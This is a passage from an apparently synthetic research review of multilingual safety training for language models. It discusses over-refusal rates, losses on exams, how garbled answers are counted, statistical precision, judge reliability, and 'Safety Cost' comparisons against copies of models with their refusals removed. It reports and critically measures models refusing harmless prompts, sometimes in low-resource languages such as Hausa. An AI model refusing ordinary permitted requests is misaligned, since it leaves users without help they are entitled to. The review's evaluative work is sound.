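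#### Over-refusal

SFT raised over-refusal in three of the four models, and DPO then lowered it in all four. Both Apertus models ended with less over-refusal than they started with, Llama with slightly more, and Olmo with far more. Olmo's increase did not appear in English, where over-refusal stayed at about 10% throughout.

Results were worse on OR-Bench, a separate English test, where DPO raised over-refusal from 27.4% to 34.6% in Apertus-8B and from 26.4% to 49.8% in Olmo. However, Neuwinger and colleagues found that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts are harmful and should be refused. Their own prompts have a similar problem, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels. A second judge classed most over-refusals after SFT as partial or hedged answers, not outright refusals.

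#### How much of the exam loss comes from safety

Llama lost 8.4 points on MMLU and 15.5 on GSM8K, among the largest losses described so far. Safety data may not have caused all of the loss, because nearly three quarters of the SFT signal was unrelated to safety. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the quality of the general instructions, and elsewhere in the paper they blame the aggressive SFT.

In other runs, they started from base models, which have had no instruction training, and ran SFT on the safety data alone, including its harmless prompts.

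| Base model | MMLU, before | Safety data only | With general mix | GSM8K, before | Safety data only | With general mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 60.1 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 49.9 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 54.1 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 52.8 | – | 56.0 | 56.3 | – |
| Olmo-3-7B | 61.7 | 61.3 | – | 75.4 | 80.8 | – |

SFT on safety data alone clearly lowered GSM8K only in Apertus-8B. In Apertus-v1.5, GSM8K was nearly nine points lower with the general mix than without it, which supports the suspicion about the mix's quality. But the mix seemed to protect knowledge during DPO, the next stage. After SFT on safety data alone, DPO lowered MMLU by 3.9 to 5.6 points in all four models. After SFT with the mix, DPO lowered MMLU by only 0.2 points in Apertus-8B and raised it in Apertus-v1.5.

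These runs can't settle the question for the instruction-trained Llama, which scored 84.0 on GSM8K, 28 points above the base model. SFT may have overwritten some of the instruction training that produced this gain. Olmo's results fit this explanation, since its scores ended close to those of an earlier checkpoint that its developers took after their own SFT stage (62.9 on MMLU and 77.1 on GSM8K). No run applied SFT on the general mix without safety data. Comparing such a run with the full run would show how much the safety data itself lowered general ability.

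### Protection in more than one language

The projection and BSO experiments used only English, and the InstructGPT work centred on English. Lim and colleagues tested Singlish and English. Neuwinger and colleagues measured safety in dozens of languages, but their exams were in English, so nobody knows how much mathematical ability Llama lost in Bengali or Swahili.

None of these studies combines its protection of general ability with a consistency loss or another cross-language term. Bu and colleagues combined such a term with DPO, whose reference model limits drift to some extent, but they did not measure how much general ability this preserved. Miao and colleagues come closer by updating only safety pathways that languages share, and they credit this restriction with preserving the model's general ability.

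Projection would be simple to combine with the consistency loss. A developer would add $\lambda$ times the gradient of the consistency loss to the gradient of the alignment loss, then project the sum. The reference sets would need examples in many languages, because English examples alone might miss a conflict like the one in Bu and colleagues' main run with Qwen, where only the multilingual exam score fell. Separate helpfulness and truthfulness directions for each of 15 languages would require 30 reference gradients at each refresh instead of two. If they were refreshed every five steps, as in the DPO runs, computing them could take longer than the safety training.

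## What safety rates and exam scores leave out

Suppose a model refused every request in all ten languages that Bu and colleagues tested. Its safety rate would be 100%, its attack success rate (ASR) would be zero, and its pairwise agreement (PAG) would be perfect. For a prompt that gets a safe answer in $k$ of $m$ languages,

$$\text{PAG} = \frac{k(k-1) + (m-k)(m-k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

With ten languages, PAG is 1 when all ten get a safe answer ($k=10$) and also when none do ($k=0$), so a model that complied with every harmful request would score the same as one that always answered safely. The lowest possible value is 0.44, when five languages get a safe answer and five do not. The untrained Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 0.50.

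The safety rate also leaves out helpfulness. The judge was supposed to give harmless answers higher scores if they were more helpful, but Bu and colleagues publish only the share of answers that scored above 5 out of 10. A curt refusal with a score of 6 therefore counts the same as a safe and useful answer with a score of 10.

Exam scores would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that answers exam questions and refuses ordinary requests that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful prompts, averaged over 60 languages. But Qwen refused 3.5% of the matching harmless prompts, and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

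Bu and colleagues trained on safety data but did not test for over-refusal. The closest evidence is in Hausa, from *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), which used the same Qwen model and also took its prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. After SFT on 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected, the model refused 40.5% of harmless Hausa prompts, up from 9.6%. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations lowered the rate to 24.5%. These runs did not use the consistency loss, so they don't measure its effect, but they show that safety data can teach this model to refuse ordinary questions in a low-resource language, such as one asking for the name of the emir of Kano.

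### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest and OR-Bench are two common tests of over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe counterparts. Without the unsafe prompts, a model could get a perfect score by answering everything. OR-Bench has about 80,000 prompts that language models produced by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones.

Both tests are in English, and XSTest relies partly on double meanings that translation can destroy. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that MORBench, a multilingual alternative, leaves out low-resource languages. A developer who adds a consistency loss for Pashto or Kurdish therefore has no standard test for those languages, which are among the most at risk.

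OR-Bench also contains prompts that a model should refuse. Suppose a share $q$ of the supposedly harmless prompts is harmful. If the model refuses a share $o$ of the truly harmless prompts and a share $s$ of the harmful ones, then

$$\text{measured over-refusal} = (1-q)\,o + q\,s$$

If $q=0.2$, roughly the share that Neuwinger and colleagues found, an ideal model would have a measured over-refusal rate of 20%, while a model that answered everything would get a perfect score of 0%.

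Refusals of harmful prompts can add at most 20 points to measured over-refusal. The 7-point rise that followed DPO in Apertus-8B could therefore have come entirely from refusing more of those prompts. The 23-point rise in Olmo is too large for that, so Olmo must also have refused more harmless requests.

The harmless prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues wrote have a similar weakness, although the researchers took some care to avoid it. They separated prompts that a model can safely answer in full from those where a useful answer must withhold details, and measured over-refusal only on the first group. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers made 600 judgments on prompts in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, which they often rejected because a softened or fictional version still read as harmful.

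Many of the other 35% are probably borderline requests that have a safe answer, rather than prompts a model should refuse. If a model should refuse them all, and the raters' sample was typical, Qwen3.5-27B would have wrongly answered at least nine tenths of them, even though it almost never helped with the openly harmful prompts. For borderline requests, a judge has to read what the model wrote, because neither refusing nor answering is clearly a mistake.

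Comparing two models on the same prompts removes part of the problem, since $q$ is the same for both. But an added term that makes a model more cautious can raise both $s$ and $o$, so native speakers still need to check the labels before anyone can attribute a rise in measured over-refusal to unnecessary refusals.

### How papers count garbled answers

Papers count invalid answers, such as gibberish, differently, and this greatly affects the results. The table shows four measurements of the same untrained model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

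| Measurement | Judge's options | How garbled answers count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bu and colleagues, safety rate in Swahili | Score from 0 to 10 | Usually as not safe | 6.11% safe |
| Bu and colleagues, ASR in Swahili | Safe, unsafe, invalid | Probably as neither | 30.79% failed |
| Qin and colleagues, ASR in Swahili | Safe, unsafe, invalid | As failures | 99.05% failed |
| Lemofouet and colleagues, refusal rate in Hausa | Safe, unsafe | Usually as refusals | 100% refused |

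Bu and colleagues write that their ASR follows MultiJail's original settings, but they don't specify whether invalid answers count as failures. A comparison with Qin and colleagues, who do count them, suggests that Bu and colleagues don't. Both teams gave GPT-4o the same instructions and tested the same model on the same 315 prompts. Their results match exactly in English, at 7.30%, and differ by less than three points in seven other languages. The gap is 5 points in Javanese and 68 in Swahili. The simplest explanation is that about 215 of the 315 Swahili answers were invalid and that Bu and colleagues left them out.

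The same rule explains an odd pair of results for MPO, which Bu and colleagues ran on Qwen as a baseline. In Swahili, the trained model had a safety rate of 4.44% on the held-out prompts, or 8 safe answers out of 180. Yet its ASR on MultiJail was 0.32%, or one harmful answer out of 315. Both figures fit a model that answers nearly every Swahili prompt with gibberish. MPO's ASR in Swahili was slightly better than the consistency loss's 0.63%, but its safety rate was 88 percentage points lower.

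This problem did not show up in the exam scores. Accuracy on the five MMMLU-lite languages in the training data, which include Swahili, was 51.17 before MPO and 51.51 after it.

Counting invalid answers as failures has the opposite drawback of making an incoherent model look dangerous. After off-policy self-distillation (MSD), Qwen-3-8B had an ASR of 63.81% in Swahili, of which 57.14 points were invalid answers and 6.67 were unsafe ones. The on-policy form had the same share of unsafe answers but an ASR of 67.62%. Invalid Swahili answers make up more than half of each form's average ASR over ten languages. Excluding them lowers the off-policy average from 9.90% to 4.19% and the on-policy average from 10.04% to 3.94%, so the on-policy form then has the lower average.

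In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, Qwen-3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, was given a Swahili question about prostitution. Before MSD, the model misread it as a question about payments for a wedding, then repeated the same few words over and over. After MSD, it recognised the harmful request in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer still made no sense. Labelling that answer simply as safe or as a failure can't show both that the model's understanding improved and that it still can't write a usable refusal.

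The Hausa study's refusal rate comes from a judge that labels each response either safe or unsafe. All five versions of the model scored 100%, including the untrained one. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model rambled about the shop without refusing. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model can appear safe because its Hausa is too weak for it to comply.

Separating out invalid answers is worthwhile, but the invalid category is less reliable than the safe and unsafe ones. Five annotators checked a sample of Qin and colleagues' answers, and any two of them agreed about 96% of the time on safe and unsafe answers but 90.2% of the time on invalid ones. They also read the answers in English machine translation, which can make broken Swahili look better or good Swahili look worse.

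#### Unreadable exam answers

Models can give invalid answers on exams too. When Bu and colleagues trained Qwen with SDRRL, its score on English MMLU fell from 76.37 to 31.57, not far above the 25 expected from guessing. Its average in the nine MMMLU-lite languages outside the training data fell only from 57.37 to 55.42. A model is unlikely to lose most of what it knows in English while keeping it in French and Hindi. SDRRL trains partly on English prompts with answers in other languages, so the model may have answered English questions in a form that the testing toolkit couldn't read. Readers can't distinguish this from lost knowledge using the exam score alone.

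### The language and quality of the answer

Bu and colleagues noticed that their trained model often replied in English to prompts in low-resource languages, but they give no figures. Their safety tests could not detect such replies because the judge's instructions don't mention the language of the answer, so an English refusal of a Swahili request counts as safe. The exam could not detect them either, because the model only has to choose an option letter.

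*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* directly measured which language the models answered in. The researchers built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts with refusals and harmful answers in 12 European languages. They used DPO to train two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. They trained on either all 12 languages or a selection of them. The test set had 1,400 prompts per language.

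| Model | Training data | ASR, six higher-resource languages | ASR, six lower-resource languages | Global-MMLU, 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | None | 59.77 | 58.99 | 52.35 |
| | English | 1.76 | 3.29 | 52.36 |
| | All 12 languages | 1.06 | 5.98 | 52.04 |
| Llama, 70 billion | None | 67.17 | 68.69 | 72.97 |
| | English | 1.17 | 9.06 | 72.88 |
| | All 12 languages | 0.17 | 0.77 | 72.73 |

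For the smaller model, English training looks at least as good as training on all 12 languages when judged by ASR and exam scores. English training gave a lower average ASR over the 12 languages (2.52% against 3.52%) and a slightly higher exam score. However, it also cut the share of answers in the prompt's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Accuracy on the German exam still rose slightly, from 53.43 to 53.81. Neither the ASR nor the exam score showed that many German speakers would no longer get an answer in German.

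The larger model almost always answered in the language of the prompt, whatever the training data. Its weakness after training on English data was safety, with an ASR of 19.80% in Slovenian. The models that Bu and colleagues trained have at most 9 billion parameters, so the smaller Llama is a better comparison for them. Even the lower-resource languages in RefusEU, such as Latvian and Slovenian, have far more training text than Pashto or Kurdish.

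The researchers also asked the models to rephrase a text, give an opinion or write a polite request, with 50 prompts per language. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, scored the fluency and correctness of each answer from 1 to 5. The smaller Llama lost more fluency and correctness in lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. In the larger Llama, whose average exam score changed by no more than a quarter of a point, most training runs improved fluency but reduced correctness, again mostly in lower-resource languages.

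Replying in English to a prompt in another language is a bigger problem on harmless requests, where the reply may be useless to the person who asked, than on harmful requests that the model refuses. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest released model in the study, almost always refused in English with the same sentence, whatever the language of the prompt. The researchers also found that forcing a small model to reply in the prompt's language can make it less safe.

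#### Refusals in Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues had a judge model, Gemini, rate the quality of each answer's Hausa as high, medium or low. The quality score gives full credit for high and half credit for medium. The test had 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, written by native speakers. Results are percentages.

| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality, harmful prompts | Quality, harmless prompts |
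|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 20.25 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 14.25 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 26.75 |
| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 | 13.25 |

SFT made refusals far more fluent, though even the best version scored only 35%. DPO then removed nearly all of the improvement. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to the DPO loss, which rewards a difference between two answers but doesn't directly reward good Hausa.

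A simpler explanation may be that DPO undid the SFT, or that the DPO runs started from the untrained model by mistake. Both DPO versions score close to the untrained model on every measure, and in the published examples they repeat its answers almost word for word. All three models replied to one Hausa question in Chinese. The results are therefore good evidence that a 100% refusal rate can hide poor Hausa, but weak evidence that DPO damages fluency.

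The share of harmless prompts refused also understates how often the model failed to help users. On the helpfulness score, a helpful answer earns full credit, a partial one half, and a refusal or non-answer none. A score of 25.6% therefore means that at least 48.8% of answers got no credit. That is about five times the untrained model's false refusal rate of 9.6%, which probably counts only explicit refusals.

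Even the helpfulness score does not measure whether an answer is true. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa dish made from millet, both SFT versions described organisations instead. The judge still rated both answers helpful and their Hausa high in quality.

### How large a difference has to be

A test uses only a sample of possible prompts, so a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent answers is correct, the standard error of the score is

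$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy near 55% on the 19,950 questions in MMMLU-lite has a standard error of 0.35 points. A safety rate of 95% on 180 prompts has a standard error of 1.6 points. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 1.4 times as large, or 0.5 points for MMMLU-lite and 2.3 points for the safety rate. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as real.

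The answers are not fully independent, however. The 180 safety prompts are the same in all ten languages, and a prompt that causes a failure in Urdu may also cause one in Pashto. MMMLU-lite has 1,425 questions per language, which may be largely the same questions in translation. In the worst case, all translations of a prompt or question would get the same result, and the effective sample size would be only 180 prompts or 1,425 questions. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for full independence and for this worst case.

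| Difference in Bu and colleagues' results | Size | SE, independent answers | SE, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Qwen: DPO alone or with added term | 29.50 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Safety, Qwen: consistency loss or cosine loss | 2.11 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| MMMLU-lite, Qwen: before or after DPO alone | 0.57 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| MMMLU-lite, Qwen: DPO alone or with added term | 1.93 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| MMMLU-lite, Qwen: GPT-4o or open-source translations | 4.85 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
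| MMMLU-lite, Gemma: DPO alone or with added term | 5.34 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The large safety gain, the harm from poorer translations and the rise in Gemma's score, whatever its cause, are unlikely to be due to chance, whether or not the answers are independent. The 0.57-point loss from DPO alone and all the differences on English MMLU could be due to chance even if the answers are independent.

The 1.93-point loss from the added term lies in between, at nearly four standard errors if the answers are independent but only one in the worst case. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than the table suggests. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.22 points for independent questions. Results for each question would show how precise the comparison is, but Bu and colleagues publish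 only averages.

The comparison between language groups is even less conclusive. The added term lowered Qwen's scores by 1.17 points more in the nine languages outside the training data than in the five inside it, but this gap has a standard error of about 1.0 even if all answers are independent. The loss may well have been the same in both groups.

For the safety rates, PAG can be used to estimate how dependent the answers in different languages are. With the consistency loss, 95.94% of Qwen's answers were safe. If results were independent across languages, those for any two languages would differ on $2 \times 0.9594 \times 0.0406$, or 7.8%, of the prompts. The published PAG of 0.9697 means they differed on only 3.0%. Failures in different languages therefore tend to occur on the same prompts, and the 1,800 answers give only about as much statistical precision as 280 independent ones.

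With this correction, the standard error of the difference between the consistency loss and the cosine loss is about 1.3 points. The cosine loss's safety advantage of 2.11 points is only 1.6 standard errors, so it may not be safer. Its exam score is 6.74 points lower, which is more than three standard errors even in the worst case. The estimate of 3.2 exam points lost for each extra point of safety could therefore be much too low.

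Only large changes in a single language's safety rate are meaningful. Qwen's rate in Chinese fell from 98.33% with DPO to 96.67% with the added term, a difference of only three prompts. Its rate in Bengali rose from 70.56% to 95.00%, which is more than six standard errors. The model with the added term gave no harmful answers to the 315 Vietnamese prompts in MultiJail, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

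The choice of judge also adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. On the same 5,000 answers from the untrained Qwen-3-8B, Qin and colleagues obtained an ASR of 22.08% with GPT-4o as judge and 17.15% with GPT-5.5. The difference is almost 5 points, while the standard error for that many independent answers is only 0.6. Across 280,000 answers from several models and methods, three judges all agreed on 85%. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

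### A minimal set of tests for an added term

To measure what an added term does, a developer needs three models: the original, one trained on the alignment loss alone, and one trained with the added term. The last two need at least three training runs each. The developer should run the same four tests on all of them in every language the model is meant to serve, including at least one low-resource language outside the training data.

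| Test | What to report | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | Safe, harmful and invalid answers, counted separately | Gibberish that passes for safety or for harm |
| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with labels checked by native speakers | Full answers, partial answers, refusals and invalid answers | Over-refusal |
| Everyday requests that need a written answer | Language, fluency, correctness and helpfulness | English replies and poor writing |
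| Multiple-choice exam | Accuracy per language and answers without a readable option | Lost knowledge, as distinct from a changed format |

For the everyday requests, a judge model can also compare each answer with the original model's, which is the idea behind a measure called Safety Cost. Native speakers should check a sample of the ratings in the original language, because the judge model may itself be poor at languages such as Pashto.

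The number of prompts determines how small a change the tests can detect. Suppose a model trained on the alignment loss alone refuses 10% of harmless prompts. With 180 prompts per language, a developer has a good chance of detecting a rise of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 5 points takes nearly 700 prompts per language, although fewer may be enough if the developer compares the models prompt by prompt. Publishing the result for every prompt would let others make the same comparison.

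The most urgent missing test of the consistency loss is one with harmless prompts. Bu and colleagues have released their code and small training set, so another team could retrain the models and run this test at modest cost.

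## The cost of safety training in released models, language by language

Researchers have tested released models with harmless prompts. Most of these models are much larger than the ones in the training experiments, and they went through their developers' own safety training, much of which is secret. None of the studies compares a model trained with an added multilingual safety objective to the same model trained without it, so they don't isolate that objective's effect. They show the drawbacks of safety training as a whole for people who write in different languages.

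### A win rate against a stripped model

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B each with a stripped version, a copy with its refusals removed. Both versions answered 300 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in each of six languages, drawn equally from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, a harder subset of OR-Bench. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer to each prompt was more helpful.

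The Safety Cost in a language $L$ is the rate at which the judge prefers the stripped version, and the marginal cost is the difference from English:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{stripped} \succ \text{released}\mid L), \qquad \text{marginal cost}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

Safety Gain measures the benefit of safety training. It is the share of MultiJail prompts that the stripped version answers unsafely minus the share that the released model does, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

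The definition of Safety Cost doesn't mention ties, although the judge can declare one. The paper's appendix treats the released model's win rate as one minus the Safety Cost, which works only if each side gets half of every tie. If $w$, $t$ and $l$ are the shares of comparisons that the stripped version wins, ties and loses, then

$$\text{Cost} = w + \tfrac{1}{2}t = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-l)$$

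Two identical models would therefore have a Safety Cost of 50%, not zero. A Safety Cost of 40% means that the released model won more often than it lost, not that users lose 40% of its usefulness. The formula leaves out any extra weight the scoring may give to clear wins, but identical models would still score 50% with it included.

### Results in six languages

The table gives the average cost over the three tests and the Safety Gain. Costs are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

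| Language | Llama, cost | Llama, gain | Qwen2.5, cost | Qwen2.5, gain | Gemma, cost | Gemma, gain | Qwen3, cost | Qwen3, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 59.4 | 17.5 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 21.6 | 34.0 | 60.0 | 33.6 | 77.5 | 55.6 | 72.4 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 18.7 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 37.6 | 76.8 | 47.0 | 69.5 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 36.9 | 76.2 | 44.1 | 70.2 |
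| Korean | 53.9 | 16.8 | 40.6 | 61.3 | 37.6 | 76.5 | 43.8 | 65.1 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 25.1 | 40.9 | 56.8 | 38.6 | 79.1 | 45.0 | 70.5 |

According to the abstract, the cost is "consistently" higher for people who write in other languages than for English speakers. That is true of Gemma and Qwen2.5, where the marginal cost averages 19.3 and 10.9 points. The average is 0.6 in Llama and −10.3 in Qwen3, where English speakers have the highest cost. With 300 prompts per language, the difference between two costs has a standard error of at most about 4 points. Gemma's gaps are far larger than that, while all of Llama's are within or close to the range that chance could produce.

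The appendix also reports Gemma's loss in general ability in French (32.0%) and Ukrainian (44.7%), with Ukrainian showing the largest gap to English in the study. Even Thai and Ukrainian, which the paper classes as low-resource, have far more training text than Swahili or Pashto, so the results don't extend to the languages that most need multilingual safety training.

#### Weaker protection at a higher cost

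Yoon and colleagues report that most of the other languages have a "double penalty" of a smaller Safety Gain and a greater loss of general ability. The table shows this in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language: three in Llama, two in Qwen2.5 and four in Gemma.

Even in these nine, the evidence is weak for at least one half of the penalty, either the smaller safety gain or the larger loss of general ability. Gemma clearly loses more general ability in the four languages than in English, but its safety gains there are at most 2.2 points below the English gain, which is less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for a gain measured on 315 prompts. The released Llama model is clearly less safe in Arabic and Vietnamese, where it answered 15.2% and 16.2% of the harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 7.9% in English, but it lost only 4.6 and 1.8 points more general ability in those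 languages than in English.

A firmer result is that safety training can protect two languages about equally but reduce general ability more in one of them. In Gemma, the Safety Gain in Chinese is within a point of the gain in English, but the loss of general ability is almost twice as large in Chinese.

#### When a low cost means little

Yoon and colleagues argue that safety training reduces Qwen3's general ability less outside English because its safeguards respond less often there, and so spoil fewer harmless answers. This explanation fits Korean, where the released model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. It fits Thai and Arabic poorly, since the rates there were 6.7% and 7.0%. In those two languages, the model seems to have been about as safe as in English while losing less general ability.

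Qwen3's figures also depend on how the model runs. The table uses its mode without step-by-step reasoning. The appendix gives another set of losses, apparently with reasoning switched on, in which the average gap to English shrinks from −10.3 points to about −1. In that set, the loss in Chinese is 6 points larger than in English, while in the table it is 2 points smaller.

Another possible explanation for Llama's similar losses across languages is that stripping removed little of its safety training. The stripped Llama gave unsafe answers to only 30% of harmful English prompts, compared with 84% for the stripped Gemma. On XSTest in English, the stripped Llama refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts and the released one refused 7. Two versions that behave this similarly should score close to 50% in any language, regardless of how safety training affected Llama.

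The paper suggests that the cost for Thai is low in Llama because Meta officially supports the language. French is evidence against this explanation, since Meta supports it too and it had the highest cost of any language in Llama, at 60.4%. The released model refused 33% of the French prompts on OR-Bench-Hard and 10% of the English ones.

### Whether the stripped version is a fair comparison

The ideal comparison would be a model given the same training without any safety data. Developers don't release such models, and a model straight from pre-training often can't hold a conversation. Yoon and colleagues therefore use the stripped version as a substitute.

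The substitute, which is the released model with its refusals removed, is noticeably worse at other tasks for two of the four models. Removing refusals lowered Gemma's average score on multilingual tests from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5, while Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than a point. This probably explains why Gemma's costs are so far below 50%. In English, the released Gemma won about 65 more comparisons in every hundred than it lost, probably because removing the refusals damaged the substitute's answers. Safety training is unlikely to have made the released model's answers that much more helpful.

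If that damage were the same in every language, it would lower all the measured costs but leave the gaps between English and other languages mostly unchanged. The test scores suggest that it was slightly greater outside English, which would make the measured gaps too small. But the tests are a poor measure of how full the answers are. The stripped Gemma's answers were typically 29% shorter than the released model's in English, 6% shorter in Chinese and 7% longer in Korean. A judge that scores fuller answers higher would mark the stripped version down most in English, which would make the cost in English look smaller.

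When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, Gemma's average gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. They also ran the comparison on 300 everyday instructions that should not trigger any safeguard. Gemma still had a gap of 6.2 points, so roughly a third of its original gap was not specific to sensitive prompts. Qwen2.5's average gap disappeared, but its gap in Chinese was larger on everyday prompts (7.1 points) than on sensitive ones (5.6), so there is no sign that safety training caused it. The two corrections probably overlap, so subtracting both would remove too much. A reasonable estimate is a gap of around 13 points in Gemma and 8 to 11 in Qwen2.5.

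### Refusals and thinner answers

Refusals account for much of the loss in general ability on the hardest prompts. The table compares Gemma's results on the two OR-Bench tests. Extra refusals are the percentage of prompts the released model refused minus the percentage the stripped version refused.

| Language | OR-Bench, extra refusals | OR-Bench, cost | OR-Bench-Hard, extra refusals | OR-Bench-Hard, cost |
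|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 7.5 | 22 | 24.0 |
| Chinese | 5 | 25.0 | 37 | 42.5 |
| Vietnamese | 8 | 25.7 | 53 | 54.0 |
| Arabic | 8 | 24.3 | 46 | 53.0 |
| Korean | 6 | 33.0 | 33 | 41.5 |
| Thai | 7 | 28.2 | 41 | 49.0 |

On OR-Bench-Hard, the loss from safety training is larger in languages where the model refuses more prompts. Gemma was more than twice as likely to refuse a prompt in Vietnamese as in English. This comparison counts refusals, so it doesn't depend on a judge's preference for longer answers, and it is the study's most direct evidence that safety training can affect languages unequally. Some of these refusals may be justified, since OR-Bench contains harmful prompts, but every language was tested on translations of the same prompts.

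On the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, refusals explain much less of the difference in cost between Korean and English. The rate of extra refusals is only 5 points higher in Korean than in English, but the cost is 25.5 points higher. The same is true of Qwen2.5 on XSTest, where the released model refused 9% of prompts in both languages, yet the cost was 34.5% in English and 52.0% in Korean.

Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons in cases where both versions complied, to find out what was missing from the answers. The most common reasons were that one answer was more practical or more thorough, followed by accuracy and clear structure. In one published pair, both versions of Qwen2.5 explained how to test security cameras, and the judge slightly preferred the stripped version because it also covered camera movement, alarm connections and record-keeping.

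The paper concludes that safety training suppresses detail and precision, but the labels can't establish that. They record why the winning version won, whichever version it was, and for Gemma and Qwen2.5 the winner was usually the released model. The mix of reasons was also similar in every language, so it doesn't explain why the loss in general ability differs between languages.

### How far the judge can be trusted

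In Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the cost in each of the five other languages is closer to 50% than the English cost is. More guessing by the judge outside English would be enough to produce this pattern, because guessing pulls any win rate towards 50%. It would raise the measured cost in the other languages for Gemma and Qwen2.5, where the English cost is below 50%, and lower it for Qwen3, where the English cost is above 50%.

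The comparison with human judgment makes judge error unlikely to be the main cause. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about a hundred pairs of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. Most disagreements were over whether to call a tie. For error alone to raise Gemma's cost in Korean from 17.5% to 37.6%, the judge would have to pick the wrong winner in about 31% of pairs, but the Korean annotator picked the opposite winner in only 9 of 98 (about 9%). Nobody made the same check in Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese.

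Replacing the judge with GPT-5.2 also changed little. The average gap in three of the models fell from 12.7 to 10.5 points in Korean and from 9.6 to 7.9 in Thai, and stayed at about 4 in Chinese. Translating the answers into English before judging them changed the measured loss in general ability by less than a point on average.

A more serious limit is that the judge is instructed not to penalise an answer for its choice of language. If a safety-trained model replied in English to a Thai question, Safety Cost would not measure the loss. Bu and colleagues' trained model often did reply in English, so anyone using Safety Cost to test an added term would need to change this instruction.

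### A replication without stripping

Yoon and colleagues also trained two models, so that neither needed stripping. Both started from the pre-trained Qwen3-8B and learned from the same 60,000 instructions, spread evenly over the six languages. One also received 20,000 more ordinary instructions in the same languages, and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. They mixed each model's data together and trained each model once.

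| Language | Cost, the two trained models | Cost, released Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

The table leaves out Korean because the small models wrote it too badly to judge. In both columns, general ability falls most in English, which suggests that stripping did not create the pattern seen in Qwen3. However, the experiment does not reproduce the paper's main finding, since general ability falls least in English in Gemma and Qwen2.5. The researchers acknowledge that they had the computing budget for only one model family.

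Besides safety, the two training sets also differ in language and in the source of their answers. One model's last 20,000 examples were in six languages, and the other's were all in English. These differences may be why the costs outside English are well below 50%. English safety data alone seems unlikely to make a model more helpful in Thai, but longer or better-written training answers could.

With that caveat, this part of the study is closest to the situation an added multilingual term is meant for, because all the safety examples were in English. The extra drop in general ability appeared only in English. The paper gives no unsafe-answer rates for these two models, but if the safeguards worked mostly in English, that may be why the drop was limited to English. A consistency loss that extended the safeguards to Thai could then reduce general ability in Thai too. Neither model was trained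 with such a loss, so this is a prediction, and training a third model with the loss would test it.

### Refusal rates in a wider set of models

Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open-weight models in more languages, but measured only ASR and over-refusal and had no comparison model. They used their HarmBench prompts in 60 languages and a second set, built from WildGuardMix, in 44. The table gives percentages averaged over the languages, with ASR on the original English HarmBench prompts shown separately.

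| Model | HarmBench ASR, English original | HarmBench ASR, 60 languages | HarmBench over-refusal | WildGuardMix ASR, 44 languages | WildGuardMix over-refusal |
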